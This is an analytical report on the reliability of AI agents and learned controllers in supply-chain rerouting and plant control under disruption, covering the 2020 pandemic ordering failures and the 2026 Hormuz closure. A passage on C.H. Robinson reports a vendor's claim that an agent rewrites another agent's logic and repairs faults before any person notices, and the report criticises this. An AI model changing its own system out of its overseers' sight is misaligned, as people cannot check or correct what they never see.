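# Reliability of AI-driven supply-chain rerouting and industrial process control under unforeseen disruption

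## What these systems decide and how they are tested

Supply-chain rerouting means changing the port, carrier, mode of transport or route for goods that a company has already ordered or shipped. Industrial process control means adjusting valves, pumps, heaters and chillers to keep a plant at its intended temperatures, pressures and flows. For decades people did both jobs using fixed rules and simple automatic control loops. Companies now give parts of each job to AI agents, programs that choose and carry out actions towards a goal over several steps. Some of these agents act without a person approving each step, so how they behave during unforeseen disruptions is important.

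If a port closes while a container of machine parts is four days away, a rerouting agent has to find another port with room, estimate the delay, book a train or lorry for the inland leg and amend the customs papers. It has hours to do this, and most of its information comes from other companies. When a chemical plant's distillation column receives a heavier batch of feedstock and its temperature begins to drift, a controller has to reset the steam valve within minutes or seconds and keep adjusting it, using the plant's own sensors. A poor booking wastes money and time, whereas moving the valve wrongly can spoil the product or, worse, push a vessel towards a fire.

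Both systems observe, act, observe the result and act again. Engineers call the rule that maps observations to actions a policy, whether a person wrote it or a computer learned it.

### Three designs and where the past enters

The oldest design separates prediction from choice. A statistical model forecasts, for example, next week's demand or a ship's arrival time. An optimiser, a program that searches for the cheapest plan within a list of constraints, then picks the order or the route. Past data shape the forecast and also supply numbers that the optimiser treats as fixed, such as the lead time (the delay between placing an order and receiving the goods).

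A textbook stock rule can fail even when its demand forecast is right. The rule places a new order when stock falls to dL + zσ√L, where d is average daily demand, L the lead time in days, σ the day-to-day variation in demand and z a safety factor. With sales of 100 units a day, a variation of 20, a lead time of nine days and a 95% chance of not running out, the reorder point is about 1,000 units. Suppose a blocked route stretches the lead time to 25 days while demand stays the same. If nothing else is on order, stock runs out after ten days and the shelf stays empty for the next fifteen.

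Plants use much the same design, called model predictive control (MPC). *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a mathematical model that predicts the process over a set window of time and an optimiser that finds the best actions within the constraints. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes uncertainty within a known model, such as a feed whose composition varies within a range, from structural uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the equations describe the plant at all. The distinction matters for unforeseen disruptions because engineers can build in a margin for the varying feed but have no obvious way to size one for a reaction that the equations leave out.

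Reinforcement learning (RL) produces a policy by trial and error against a numerical reward, and it needs a great many trials. Devarakonda and colleagues cite a game-playing agent that went through about 45,000 years of simulated play in ten months, and a robot hand that needed 13,000 years of simulated practice to handle a Rubik's cube. No plant can run that many trials, so developers usually train in a simulator. Bloor and colleagues describe one method that trains the policy at length on an approximate model, then continues training on the real process so that the policy adapts to the differences between the two.

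A policy trained in a simulator learns from the simulator's equations, the disturbances its builders included, and the reward they wrote. If training never included a jammed valve, the policy has no learned response to one, though it will still output a valve position. Offline reinforcement learning instead trains only on stored records and tends to overrate actions that rarely appear in them. These records are often limited because operators try to keep the inputs steady. *PID is the future*, an August 2026 conference talk, points out that most control applications, and process control especially, lack data in which the inputs moved far enough to be informative.

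In the newest design, a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, controls a set of tools. A tool is a function that the model can call by writing a request in a fixed format, such as a request to look up a sailing schedule, book a slot or read a sensor. The system relies on past experience through the model's training text, the operating procedures in its instructions, and the tools, which their developers built for the cases they had in mind. The advantage of this design in a disruption is that the model can use information such as a port authority's closure notice, which a demand forecaster can't take as input. But the procedure may prescribe a step that no longer makes sense, or there may be no tool for the needed action. The model also answers unprecedented and routine cases in the same fluent prose, so a reader can't tell them apart by tone.

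Many real systems combine methods. Bloor and colleagues describe one in which a reinforcement learning agent sets economic schedules and a model predictive control layer beneath it enforces the constraints.

### How conditions change, and why errors grow

A situation is out of distribution when it is unlike the data or simulated conditions a model was trained on. The term covers several kinds of problems, and a system that handles one may fail at another.

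Sometimes a disruption produces inputs unlike any in a system's records. For example, a freight model with data on queues of at most a dozen ships might have to handle a queue of ninety, or a refinery controller might have to handle crude oil with twice the sulphur of any recorded batch. Software can often detect such inputs because they lie outside the recorded range.

In other cases the inputs look ordinary but actions stop having their usual results. Diverting a container to the neighbouring port used to add three days, but now adds three weeks because every other shipper has done the same. Opening a cooling valve to 40% used to remove a known amount of heat, but now removes less because deposits have fouled the heat exchanger. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines this as a change in p(s′ | s, a), the probability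 of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. Checking only the inputs will miss this change because the evidence arrives only after the system has acted.

Measurements can also be false or missing. A carrier's data feed may keep showing an arrival date for a ship that has dropped anchor, or a temperature sensor may stick at 80°C while the process vessel heats up. This changes p(o | s), the probability of an observation o given the true state s. A stuck sensor is hard for any novelty detector to catch, because 80°C may be the most typical reading in the archive. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a library for testing RL policies, groups sensor noise, bias and missing feedback in this category, and also covers changes in latency, the delay between observation and action. A port closure can cause all of these kinds of change at once: record queues, slower detours and stale tracking data.

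Each action these systems take alters their next input. Unlike a wrong weather forecast, which leaves the weather unchanged, a controller's error changes the plant, and the controller must then act on the altered state. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) explains how one error leads to another in robots that learn by copying an expert. Small errors carry the robot into positions that are rare in the expert's demonstrations, where it has to act on unfamiliar observations and errs again.

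Whether a system damps or amplifies errors, a property that control engineers study as stability, matters more than the size of each mistake. Suppose every step adds a new error of one unit and multiplies the existing error by k. If k is 0.8, the total settles at 1/(1 − 0.8), or five units. If k is 1.1, the total exceeds 1,100 units after fifty steps. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) states formally that, in the bad cases, a learned policy's error when it runs the system is exponentially larger than its error on the expert's recorded states. A low error on past data is therefore weak evidence that a policy will perform well in operation.

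The same loop can also correct mistakes. A thermostat turns on the heater whatever the reason a room is cold, so it can compensate for an open window that its designer never considered, as long as the heater still works. Supply chains have both correcting and amplifying loops. When the amplifying loops dominate, swings in orders grow from the retailer up to the factory, which is known as the bullwhip effect.

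### The layers around a plant controller

A learned controller in a plant is usually part of a larger control hierarchy. *Understand Advanced Process Control* (2016), from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes the layers. Sensors and valves form the base. Above them are regulatory loops, each of which keeps one quantity near its target. Most use PID control, which computes a correction from the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. AIChE estimates that about five billion such loops are running. It compares this kind of feedback to driving by the rear-view mirror, because the loop responds only to an error that has already happened.

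Advanced process control (APC) sits above the PID loops and coordinates many of them, usually with MPC. The distributed control system (DCS), the plant's main set of control computers, typically runs the PID loops and carries commands from operators and APC to the equipment. A learned controller may send targets to the PID loops or move valves directly. One has run part of a chemical plant owned by the Japanese firm ENEOS since 2022.

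*Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes the protective layers that come next. Alarms alert an operator to a condition that needs timely action. Interlocks block any control action that might start a hazard, whether an operator or a computer initiates it. Trips detect that the plant has crossed a safe limit and bring it to a safe state. These safety systems should be independent of ordinary control, so that one fault cannot disable both. The International Electrotechnical Commission's process-industry standard, IEC 61511-1 (IEC, 2003), requires this separation wherever the ordinary control system does not itself meet the standard. The outer layers include relief valves and evacuation plans.

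These rules let designers claim only limited reliability for the control layer. Under the 2003 text, designers may not assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or that it cuts a risk tenfold or more. HSE treats operators as little more reliable, giving one in ten as the typical chance that a person fails to take the correct action when a well-designed system prompts it, and one in a hundred as the lowest achievable.

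For functions that must do better, the general standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Level 1, the least demanding, allows a function in continuous operation an average of one dangerous failure every 100,000 to 1,000,000 hours, or every 11 to 114 years of unbroken running, according to the table in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector* (Fowler, 2022). Each higher level is ten times stricter. Fowler stresses that a SIL applies to a safety function, not to a system or component. An engineer can sensibly claim SIL 1 for "close the feed valve at high pressure", but calling a controller "SIL 1" is imprecise.

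The quality of the controller matters even when the plant has an independent trip. For protection that acts only occasionally, the accident rate equals the rate of demands on it multiplied by its chance of failing on demand. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* reprints this relation from the IEC's explanation. If a trip fails once in a hundred demands and the controller upsets the plant once in ten years, an accident follows once in a thousand years. If a new controller upsets the plant every second year, an accident follows once in two hundred years with the same trip. This calculation holds only if the trip and the controller are adequately independent.

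Freight has few equivalent safeguards. A company can cap the value of a booking or require a signature above some amount, and a carrier can refuse the cargo. But these limits often depend on the same order data as the agent, and no separate device returns a misrouted container to a safe state. Somebody may still notice an error over the following hours or days. Most errors cause financial losses rather than deaths, but misrouted medicines can put lives at risk.

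### From past data to direct control

Companies usually bring a learned system into service by degrees, and each degree yields a different kind of evidence.

Developers first test a system on past data because this is cheap. They run it on old orders or plant logs and compare its choices with what people did and what happened next. This exposes poor forecasts and broken constraints, but it cannot show the result of an action that nobody took. It also cannot show how errors compound, because the recorded inputs do not respond to the system's choices. Past data also include only disruptions that have already happened. Developers can hold one back to simulate a surprise, but this may not work with a language model, because its training text may include accounts of how the crisis ended.

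In a simulator, the inputs respond to the system's decisions. Developers can simulate closed ports, stuck sensors and fouled heat exchangers thousands of times without causing harm. Devarakonda and colleagues describe PC-Gym, a process-control simulator that generates disturbances and lets users compare a learned policy with an MPC benchmark. Simulators are the best place to find instability, but they include only events that somebody thought of. They can combine known faults in surprising ways, but they cannot produce a mechanism missing from their equations.

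In silent running, the system receives live data and logs what it would have done, while a person makes the actual decisions. This exposes it to dropped messages, mislabelled fields and late readings that no simulator contained. If a real disruption occurs during the trial, developers also see for the first time how the system responds to an event nobody scripted. However, a three-month trial has only about a 2.5% chance of catching an event that happens once in ten years. The system also sees only situations that the person's decisions produced, so the trial can't show how its own errors would build on each other.

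In the advisory stage, the system proposes actions and a human accepts or rejects them. Accepted proposals have real effects, so this stage can reveal when an action no longer produces the result it once did. The reviewer's corrections can also be used to retrain the system. DAgger, a training method that *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* summarises, collects an expert's corrections for the situations the learned policy reached and retrains the policy on them. But results from this stage reflect the reviewer and the software together. A good reviewer rejects the worst proposals, which makes the software look safer than it is alone. Tired reviewers may approve everything, and a crisis produces more proposals just when reviewers have the least time to read them.

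Under limited direct control, the system acts without a reviewer but only within narrow bounds, such as one unit of the plant, low-value shipments, or small valve movements. Guardrails, which are hard limits imposed from outside the model, cap each action, and a conventional controller or human operator can take over as a fallback. Devarakonda and colleagues describe one scheme in which a supervisor program watches for states the policy has not encountered, retrains the policy when one appears, and uses a table of safe backup actions if the retraining fails. This stage is the first real test of the closed loop. It also tests the handover to the fallback, provided someone triggers it deliberately. The bounds that make the trial safe also keep the system away from extreme conditions, so a year without problems gives little evidence of how it would perform outside those bounds.

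### What a clean record proves

If no failure has occurred in n trials, and n is above 30, statisticians put the upper 95% limit on the probability of failure at about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explained this rule to surgeons who were reporting operations without complications. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

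If an agent has completed 300 reroutings without a failure, its failure rate is at most about 1%, at 95% confidence. A firm that reroutes 5,000 containers a year could still have as many as 50 failures a year.

Even the 1% bound relies on a rule that assumes independent trials with a constant probability of failure, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook, explains. Freight seldom meets those conditions. Three hundred reroutings around a single storm, for example, are closer to one trial than to 300. The bound also covers only conditions like those tried. If twelve of the 300 cases involved a closed port, the evidence on closed ports is twelve trials without a failure, and the exact bound on the failure rate is 22%. If none did, the record sets no bound for closed ports.

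Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, object to relying on the rule even where it applies. They recommend that analysts state what they already know about the risk and combine it with the record, and they warn that a cautious upper bound can backfire when someone uses it in later calculations. For example, a planner might budget for a 1% failure rate when 1% is only the upper bound, not the expected rate. The advice is sound for familiar failures, but analysts have little prior knowledge about an event without precedent, so the answer will mostly reflect their guess.

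For a controller that runs continuously, evidence of reliability is counted in hours instead of trials. One year (8,760 hours) without a dangerous failure puts an upper bound on the dangerous failure rate of about one per 2,900 hours, which is about 34 times too high for SIL 1. To meet the SIL 1 limit from running time alone, a plant would need about 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, equal to 34 years of one controller or one year of 34 identical ones, under conditions similar to those the controller will face in future.

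## Retail ordering systems in the pandemic of 2020

In the spring of 2020, shoppers changed what they bought faster than retailers' software could learn the new pattern. This was the first widely reported case in which demand was unlike the data used to train automated ordering and fulfilment systems. Heaven (2020) described the change in Amazon searches in *Our Weird Behavior During the Pandemic is Messing with AI Models*, an article for MIT Technology Review. Phone cases, phone chargers and Lego usually topped the list of searches but dropped off it within a few days. Heaven reported that in the week of 12 April, the ten most common searches were all for masks, paper goods, hand sanitiser and disinfectants.

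Those searches show a sudden change in what Amazon's customers wanted, but they don't show what its ordering software bought, so they aren't evidence that the software failed. Futurism's summary of Heaven's article gives the clearest report of a failure. An online retailer, which Futurism doesn't name, had a system that was ordering stock that no longer matched what was selling. Opinions differed on how common this was. In the extract published by the Benton Institute, the consultancy Pactera Edge claims that "automation is in tailspin", while other firms describe systems that were still working, but only just, with staff correcting them by hand when needed.

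The Verge's *The algorithms big companies use to manage their supply chains don't work*, published in April 2020, describes a Walmart program that uses stock levels, past purchases and discounts to recommend how much of each product to order. A supply chain manager, who spoke anonymously because he lacked permission, said that the recommendations were changing more often and that staff were checking them more often. He did not say how many orders were bad or when things returned to normal. The headline's claim that such algorithms "don't work during pandemics" goes well beyond what he said.

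### Instacart and the fall from 93% to 61%

Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, published more detail. Customers choose groceries in its app, and workers called shoppers collect them from supermarkets. Instacart doesn't order the supermarkets' stock, so it has to guess what is on their shelves. It says its model estimates the probability that a shopper will find each product in each store. When the probability is low, the app suggests that the customer pick a replacement in advance.

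*How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020), a Fortune article of 9 June, reports that starting in mid-March, an Instacart metric fell from 93% to 61%. Later retellings treat this metric as the accuracy of Instacart's model. For example, *How COVID-19 has infected AI models* (Deshpande, 2020), a software vendor's blog post, says the model correctly predicted product availability 93% of the time before the pandemic and 61% of the time in March.

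That reading is probably wrong, because Vanian describes the metric as one "used to evaluate how many items are found at a store". In Progressive Grocer's *Instacart Has Algorithms for Avocados*, Instacart's chief technology officer gives almost the same numbers for the company's "found rate", or how often an item is on the shelf where it should be. The rate was usually above 90%, but it was 60% in late March. Instacart's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic* likewise reports a drop of nearly 30% in ordered items that shoppers found.

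The found rate can fall sharply even when the model's predictions stay accurate. Suppose the model gives toilet paper a 60% chance of being in stock at each of 100 stores, and shoppers find it in 60 of them. The found rate is only 60%, but the predictions are accurate. Instacart can also raise the found rate without improving its predictions, by hiding doubtful items from customers. The model did get worse in 2020. Instacart acknowledged in a later post that the gap between predicted and actual availability had grown, but did not say by how much.

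Recovery by the same measure was slow. Vanian puts it at about 85% in early June, so Instacart had reversed three-quarters of the drop after some twelve weeks. The technology chief said it later rose back above 90%, but his interview is undated. All of these figures come from the company.

Instacart's staff did much of the repair by hand. They ran the model once an hour, which Vanian says was three times as often as before, and built a tool for retailers to submit their purchase limits for scarce goods. They also changed the thresholds that decide which items customers see. Instacart explains that the models respond slowly to abrupt shifts because they need many observations. Staff can change a threshold without retraining a model, and can set a different one for each retailer, place or type of product.

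### Fresh data or enough data

Instacart also trained its model on data from a shorter period. Vanian reports that the company used up to ten days of records instead of several weeks, while Instacart says it used 30 days before the crisis and one week, or even three days, during it. The company's machine learning director described this to Vanian as a tradeoff between the amount of data and how recent it was.

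Averaging over fewer days picks up a sudden change sooner but makes the estimate less precise. In a hypothetical example, shoppers look for an item four times a day in one store and normally find it 90% of the time. Overnight, the chance of finding it falls to 40%. Three days later, a 30-day average still gives 85%, a ten-day average gives 75%, and a three-day average gives the correct 40%. But the three-day average rests on only twelve observations, so its standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is about 14 percentage points. Ten days of stable conditions would reduce the standard error to 8 points, and a month would reduce it to between 4 and 5.

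If shoppers seek an item once every five days, a ten-day window contains two observations, hardly enough to estimate demand. A model can also use data from similar products and nearby stores, which helps as long as the crisis affects them alike. A short window also misses slower patterns, such as the change in demand before a holiday. It was probably still worth using in June 2020, because conditions kept changing. Vanian notes that the protests after George Floyd's death changed shopping habits, opening hours and stock within a week.

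### How an ordering rule falls short and then overshoots

Ordering stock is harder than predicting availability because the effects of a bad order appear later, when the goods arrive. Suppose a shop sells an average of 100 units of a product a week, with a standard deviation of 20 and a lead time of two weeks. With a safety factor of 1.65, it keeps its stock, including units already on order, at 2 × 100 + 1.65 × 20 × √2, or about 247 units. If demand then jumps to 300 a week, customers will want 600 units in the two weeks before any new order can arrive. The shop will be about 353 units short, regardless of what it orders after the jump.

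The next orders depend on the forecast. Exponential smoothing, a common method, averages the latest week's demand with the previous forecast, giving each a set weight. If weekly demand jumps from 100 to 300 and stays there, and the latest week has a weight of 0.2, the forecast rises from 100 to 140, 172, 198 and then 218 after four weeks. This assumes that the shop records all demand. Once the shelf is empty, the till records no sales, so a forecast based on sales rises even more slowly.

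If demand then falls back to 100, the forecast is too high instead of too low. A forecast of 218 has raised the stock target to about 483 units, but the shop now needs only 247, and the excess equals more than two weeks of normal sales. A week later the forecast has fallen only to 194, and the rule orders another 53 units when the shop should buy nothing. A weight of 0.6 would have raised the forecast to 295 after four weeks and lowered it to 178 one week after the fall. In ordinary times, however, that weight roughly doubles the random variation in the forecast, from about 7 units to 13, a tradeoff similar to Instacart's.

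The Verge reports a real case of the overshoot. A supplier's product sold 40% more at a major retailer in March 2020, and the retailer placed a huge order for April. The supplier knew that demand had already crashed and told the retailer to buy less, and the retailer adjusted its order. The correction came from a person outside the ordering system who had newer information. At Stitch Fix, a clothing retailer, people inside the company were in a position to make such corrections. Its software only recommends clothes to human stylists, who make the final choice. *A.I. algorithms had to change when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior* (Pressman, 2020) reports that the stylists had to anticipate customers' tastes themselves while the recommendations were out of date.

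### Whether anyone could have forecast it

Joel Beal co-founded Alloy, an analytics company that worked with the supplier in the March case. He told The Verge that "no model can predict" the pandemic, and he expected companies to spend less effort on forecasting and more on responding to current conditions. Anna Nagurney, who models supply chains at the University of Massachusetts, thought even firms that had tested their forecasts against SARS or H1N1 would not have allowed for a shock of this size. She thought the models could still be used with different input data, but David Simchi-Levi of MIT warned that they would be less accurate than before.

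If they are right, it is unfair to mark a system down for missing the first week of March, and the better test is how quickly it recovers. The claim is somewhat too strong, because an American retailer with access to Italian data could have had some warning, even if no model trained on American sales could have predicted the change. The Benton Institute's extract shows pandemic-related searches peaking first in Italy, then in Spain, France, Canada and the United States. Speed alone is also too generous a test, because a system that responds quickly to a spike in demand can order far too much stock as the spike ends. A fuller test would count both the weeks of empty shelves and the unsold stock afterwards.

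In September 2020, Marketplace's *Grocers are scrambling to face another pandemic panic* reported that the algorithms grocers use to decide how much to order were not very predictive because they could not account for unusual buying.

### Learned ordering policies since 2020

Newer systems drop the separate forecast and train a neural network to choose order quantities directly. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) describes one that Amazon built. The network places orders in a simulator that replays past weeks of demand, prices and delivery times, and training adjusts the network to increase revenue minus purchasing cost. To correct for stockouts, Amazon's researchers estimate lost demand from the number of people who viewed a product's page while it was unavailable.

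The replay works only if the retailer's orders do not affect demand, prices or delivery times, which the paper assumes. This assumption is doubtful in a panic, because empty shelves can cause more hoarding and one very large buyer can lengthen a supplier's queue.

Amazon's researchers used weekly records of 80,000 products from April 2017 to August 2019. They trained an ordering policy on the first 104 weeks and tested it on the last 19, so the test ended months before the pandemic. The policy earned 79% of what perfect foresight would have earned, compared with 65% for a newsvendor rule, the textbook method of balancing the cost of running out against the cost of unsold stock. That is a gain of 21%, although the figure in the paper's text is 23%. The gain was only 7% over a simple adjustment of the newsvendor rule, which reached 74%. The researchers also built their simulator on the assumption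 that suppliers always deliver the full quantity, which would have been especially unsafe in 2020.

Amazon then ran a live trial on 10,000 products for 26 weeks, assigning each at random to the learned policy or to the existing newsvendor system. The learned policy held about 12% less stock, give or take 6 points, with no detectable change in revenue. Madeka and colleagues do not give the trial's dates or report its response to any shock. Holding less stock saves money in ordinary weeks but may worsen shortages in a crisis. If the invented shop had cut its 247 units by 12%, its shortage would have grown from 353 to about 383. The effect at Amazon would depend on which products lost stock, because trimming slow sellers would do little harm.

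Amazon's later work addresses some of these gaps. Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues (2023), in *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics*, add a learned model of deliveries in which an order can arrive in several shipments or fall short, for example 75 units for an order of 100. They report that the resulting policy beat traditional systems in a live randomised trial. The delivery model is closer to the supply problems of 2020, but it is fitted to past deliveries and still has to extrapolate when suppliers fail in a new way. *Neural Coordination and Capacity Control for Inventory Management* (2024) covers limits that many products share, and its system beat a model predictive control baseline on replayed data. Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025), in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, build known properties of good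 ordering rules into the network.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the evidence before 2026 as limited to benchmarks, although Amazon had already run live trials. It treats a full-scale deployment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, as a different kind of case. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which has co-authors from Alibaba, reports that since October 2025 one learned policy has managed restocking for all the products Alibaba sells itself on its Tmall site, over a million combinations of product and warehouse. The network sets a target stock level, and the system orders the difference between that target and the stock already held or on order, as in the invented shop.

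Xie and colleagues trained the ordering policy on July to September 2024 and tested it on February to April 2025. Neither period included a shock comparable to the pandemic. A live pilot in July 2024 cut the time that goods sat in stock by 9.5 days, but Alibaba had picked problem products with plenty of room to improve. After the main rollout in April 2025, the reduction was one day for imported goods and two for domestic ones compared with a simulation of the old system, with no distinguishable change in how often products ran out. A later stability check used July and August because those months are calm.

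According to the same paper, an earlier learned system at Alibaba dealt mainly with suppliers delivering less than ordered during the pandemic. That system needed a separate model for each group of similar products. The new one is easier to maintain, but Xie and colleagues acknowledge that it may leave too little stock if delivery times become highly random.

It is unknown how fast Alibaba's ordering system would recover from a jump in demand. Recent sales feed directly into the target, so orders would start to rise without retraining. But the network used data from calm months to learn how much weight to give recent sales, and if most jumps in those months were brief, it may discount the start of a lasting one. Alibaba aims to retrain every month and a half on the latest 90 days of data. If a shock came just after a retraining, the old weights would stay in place for about 45 days, and half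 the data for the next retraining would still predate the shock. The company could retrain early, but one training trial takes about 24 hours and the published test used ten in sequence, so repeating that process would take about ten days.

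## Freight agents and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

At the end of February 2026, war closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea passage into the Persian Gulf, and companies with goods already at sea had to decide where to land them. By then several logistics companies were selling or running AI agents to deal with disrupted shipments. Almost all public information about these agents comes from the companies themselves.

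### What the agents may do

The Chicago company project44, which tracks freight for shippers, launched its AI Ocean Exceptions Agent on 2 March, two days after the war began. The agent deals only with containers that change ships at an intermediate port, which sometimes miss the second ship. According to project44 (2026), it monitors these shipments, contacts the carrier when a container seems likely to miss its ship, and retrieves the later sailings available. An analyst then decides the rebooking. The agent can therefore send messages itself but can only advise on bookings, where a mistake is more serious.

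According to project44, the agent cuts the work before a rebooking from hours to under five minutes and spots the risk up to 35 hours before carriers' standard updates. Both are the company's own figures from early deployments, so they are little evidence of how the agent performs when a strait is closed. The 35 hours are also hard to interpret because the announcement gives no error rate, and a detector can always warn earlier by raising more false alarms. The company also promises that the agent won't slow down during port strikes or severe weather, but that promise doesn't cover the quality of the options it finds.

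C.H. Robinson, an American logistics company that manages about 37 million shipments a year, claims much more autonomy for its software. Computer Weekly's *Tracking AI in the supply chain* reports that the company's Lean AI handles 92% of its fourth-party logistics shipments, which C.H. Robinson manages wholly for a client. The software creates orders, chooses carriers and routes, and handles exceptions and payment. A newer agent, Lean AI Engineer, analyses the results and changes Lean AI's logic. Jordan Kass, a vice-president, says it will "heal itself when something breaks", before an alert sounds or a person notices.

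These figures, like the earlier ones, come from the company and have no error rate. The 92% measures how widely C.H. Robinson uses the software, not how often staff had to step in or how many of the exceptions ended well. The self-repair is even harder to assess, because people can't check a repair if they never noticed the fault. Learning from results also gets harder in a long disruption. A container's routing may take weeks to prove good or bad, and by then the port queue that determined the result has changed. Instacart faced much the same problem in 2020 when it chose how many days of old data to keep.

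In October 2026 C.H. Robinson extended its AI agents to international freight forwarding. *C.H. Robinson deploys AI agents to accelerate global freight routing* (Indian Transport & Logistics, 2026) reports the company's results, which mainly concern price quotes. The company says the agents produced over 80,000 quotes, each in two or three minutes instead of up to three days. Checking a quote is much easier for staff than retrieving a container sent to the wrong port.

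### Pilots that fell short

Eleven days before the war, Torres Arpi Acero (2026) reported in *After AI agent pilots underperformed* that early pilots of AI agents in supply chains had failed to produce measurable gains in operations or profit. Companies were responding by giving up on end-to-end automation and instead assigning responsibility for each decision, cleaning up their data and limiting agents to narrower tasks.

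The trade publication TechTarget reports that Mercury, which ships temperature-controlled medical goods, narrowed the data its internal chatbot could use. The first version failed because it drew on outdated files that contradicted newer ones. Mercury rebuilt it using only verified, current documents, and it became reliable enough to answer coordinators' questions. Mercury's chief executive, Josh Medow, doesn't plan to let AI act alone where many parties are involved. He gives the example of a delayed flight from Boston to London, which may require finding another carrier, weighing the customer's options, and telling the customs broker and the recipient.

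Software vendors disagree about what holds agents back. In the same article, Chris Burchett of Blue Yonder says that agents are limited in conditions their developers did not program them for, while David Vallejo of SAP thinks the technology is probably ahead of customers' willingness to trust it. project44 blames poor integration with the way logistics teams work rather than the models, but it sells integrated agents and so has an interest in that diagnosis. Vallejo may be right about routine work, but customers who have seen no error rates have little reason to trust the agents more.

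Narrowing an agent's task makes it more reliable by limiting it to cases like those its developers tested. But in a crisis, fewer cases fit the task, so staff must handle more cases themselves.

### Counting the diversions

The war began on 28 February with American and Israeli strikes on Iran. Iran's Revolutionary Guard declared the strait closed, and the major shipping lines stopped sending ships through. project44's *The closure of the Strait of Hormuz causes mass diversions* (2026) reports that the closure raised container freight diversions from 218 to 1,010 a day, with a peak of 2,363 on 5 March. The carrier MSC accounted for 59% of the diversions. After four weeks the total was 34,294, according to project44's *One month after Hormuz disruption, shipping networks reshape around new routes*.

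These numbers count shipments, not ships. project44's *Hormuz Week 20* defines a diversion as a shipment whose scheduled port of call changes while it is in transit, and Schuler (2026), in *Container Shipping Diversions Surge 360% Amid Hormuz Closure*, also describes the daily figures as shipments. FreightWaves' *34,000 shipping routes diverted from Hormuz disruption* says that 34,000 ships changed route, but that number is too high for ships. Over four weeks it comes to about 1,200 a day, nearly nine times the number of ships that passed through the strait daily in 2025.

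The diversion count in project44's *Hormuz diversions plateau at 4x baseline* (2026) covers only freight on the company's own platform and leaves out new services that avoid the Gulf altogether. The baseline also changed between reports, from 218 a day in the first brief, or about 1,530 a week, to 1,118 a week in the twentieth-week report. The numbers are good enough to show a large and lasting disruption, but not to measure its exact size.

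They also don't count decisions by shippers' agents. After the carriers changed the ports of call, a shipper's software had to work out the next steps, such as booking a lorry from a different port, amending the customs papers and warning the factory. An analyst who keeps the final decision, as at project44, can soon become the bottleneck. Suppose an analyst normally deals with 20 disrupted containers a day and needs ten minutes to decide each one, even when the agent has prepared every option. That takes three hours and twenty minutes. If the number of containers rises by a factor of 4.6, as diversions did in early March, the analyst has about 92 containers and over fifteen hours of decisions a day.

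The ports that took the cargo then became congested. At Navi Mumbai, on India's west coast, the time that imported containers spent in port rose from under 12 days at the closure to 23.47 days in the fourth week, according to project44's one-month brief. The company's *Sixteen weeks after Hormuz disruption* gives different figures for the same port, with 4.88 days in the first week and an increase every week to 19.85 days in the sixteenth. The two sets of figures are compatible only if project44 changed its definition or its sample. The wait about doubled in the first set and roughly quadrupled in the second, and an agent choosing between ports in March would have worked with a very different waiting time depending on which set it used.

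### No other way into the Gulf

The obvious precedent was the Red Sea crisis of 2023 and 2024, when attacks near Yemen led carriers to send ships around the Cape of Good Hope. The voyage took longer, but containers still reached ports such as Rotterdam. With the Strait of Hormuz closed, however, ships from the open ocean have no other route to Abu Dhabi, Jebel Ali in Dubai, or Hamad in Qatar.

A route planner typically represents ports as points and sea legs as links, each with a time and a cost, and searches for the cheapest path to a fixed destination. If the Red Sea link is deleted, the planner can still find a longer path, but deleting the Hormuz link cuts the Gulf ports off from the rest of the network, so the search finds no path, however well the planner has learned to estimate delays. Someone first has to allow a different port of discharge and add the roads from there to the customer.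 An agent trained or tested on the Red Sea crisis would have practised estimating long voyages but not replacing the destination.

There was no useful historical data on the new road links either. The main substitute for Jebel Ali was Khor Fakkan, a port on the east coast of the United Arab Emirates, outside the strait. Its owners had built it to transfer containers between ships rather than onto lorries. EnterpriseAM's *The war is pushing Gulf container trade to ports outside Hormuz* (2026) reports that weekly throughput rose from about 8,000 to 65,000 TEU (twenty-foot equivalent units) after the operator, Gulftainer, added a complex of truck gates. That was the port's limit in October. A model fitted to the port's past throughput would have greatly underestimated its capacity, and one that assumed no limit would have overestimated it.

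A language-model agent could in principle read a port's notice and propose unloading the goods at another port, if its tools and procedures allow it. Researchers have studied this mainly in simulations, and no company has published an example of an agent working out such a plan by itself during the closure.

### The strait from March to December

Haver Analytics' *The Economics of a Chokepoint Crisis* (2026) records a partial reopening of the Strait of Hormuz from 17 June to 14 July, after which the strait effectively closed again. On 20 July the Houthi movement in Yemen declared a blockade of the Bab el-Mandeb, the southern entrance to the Red Sea. This threatened the port of Jeddah, which had been taking cargo for Saudi Arabia's Gulf coast. An agent that had learned by June to send Saudi freight through the Red Sea now had to reassess that route.

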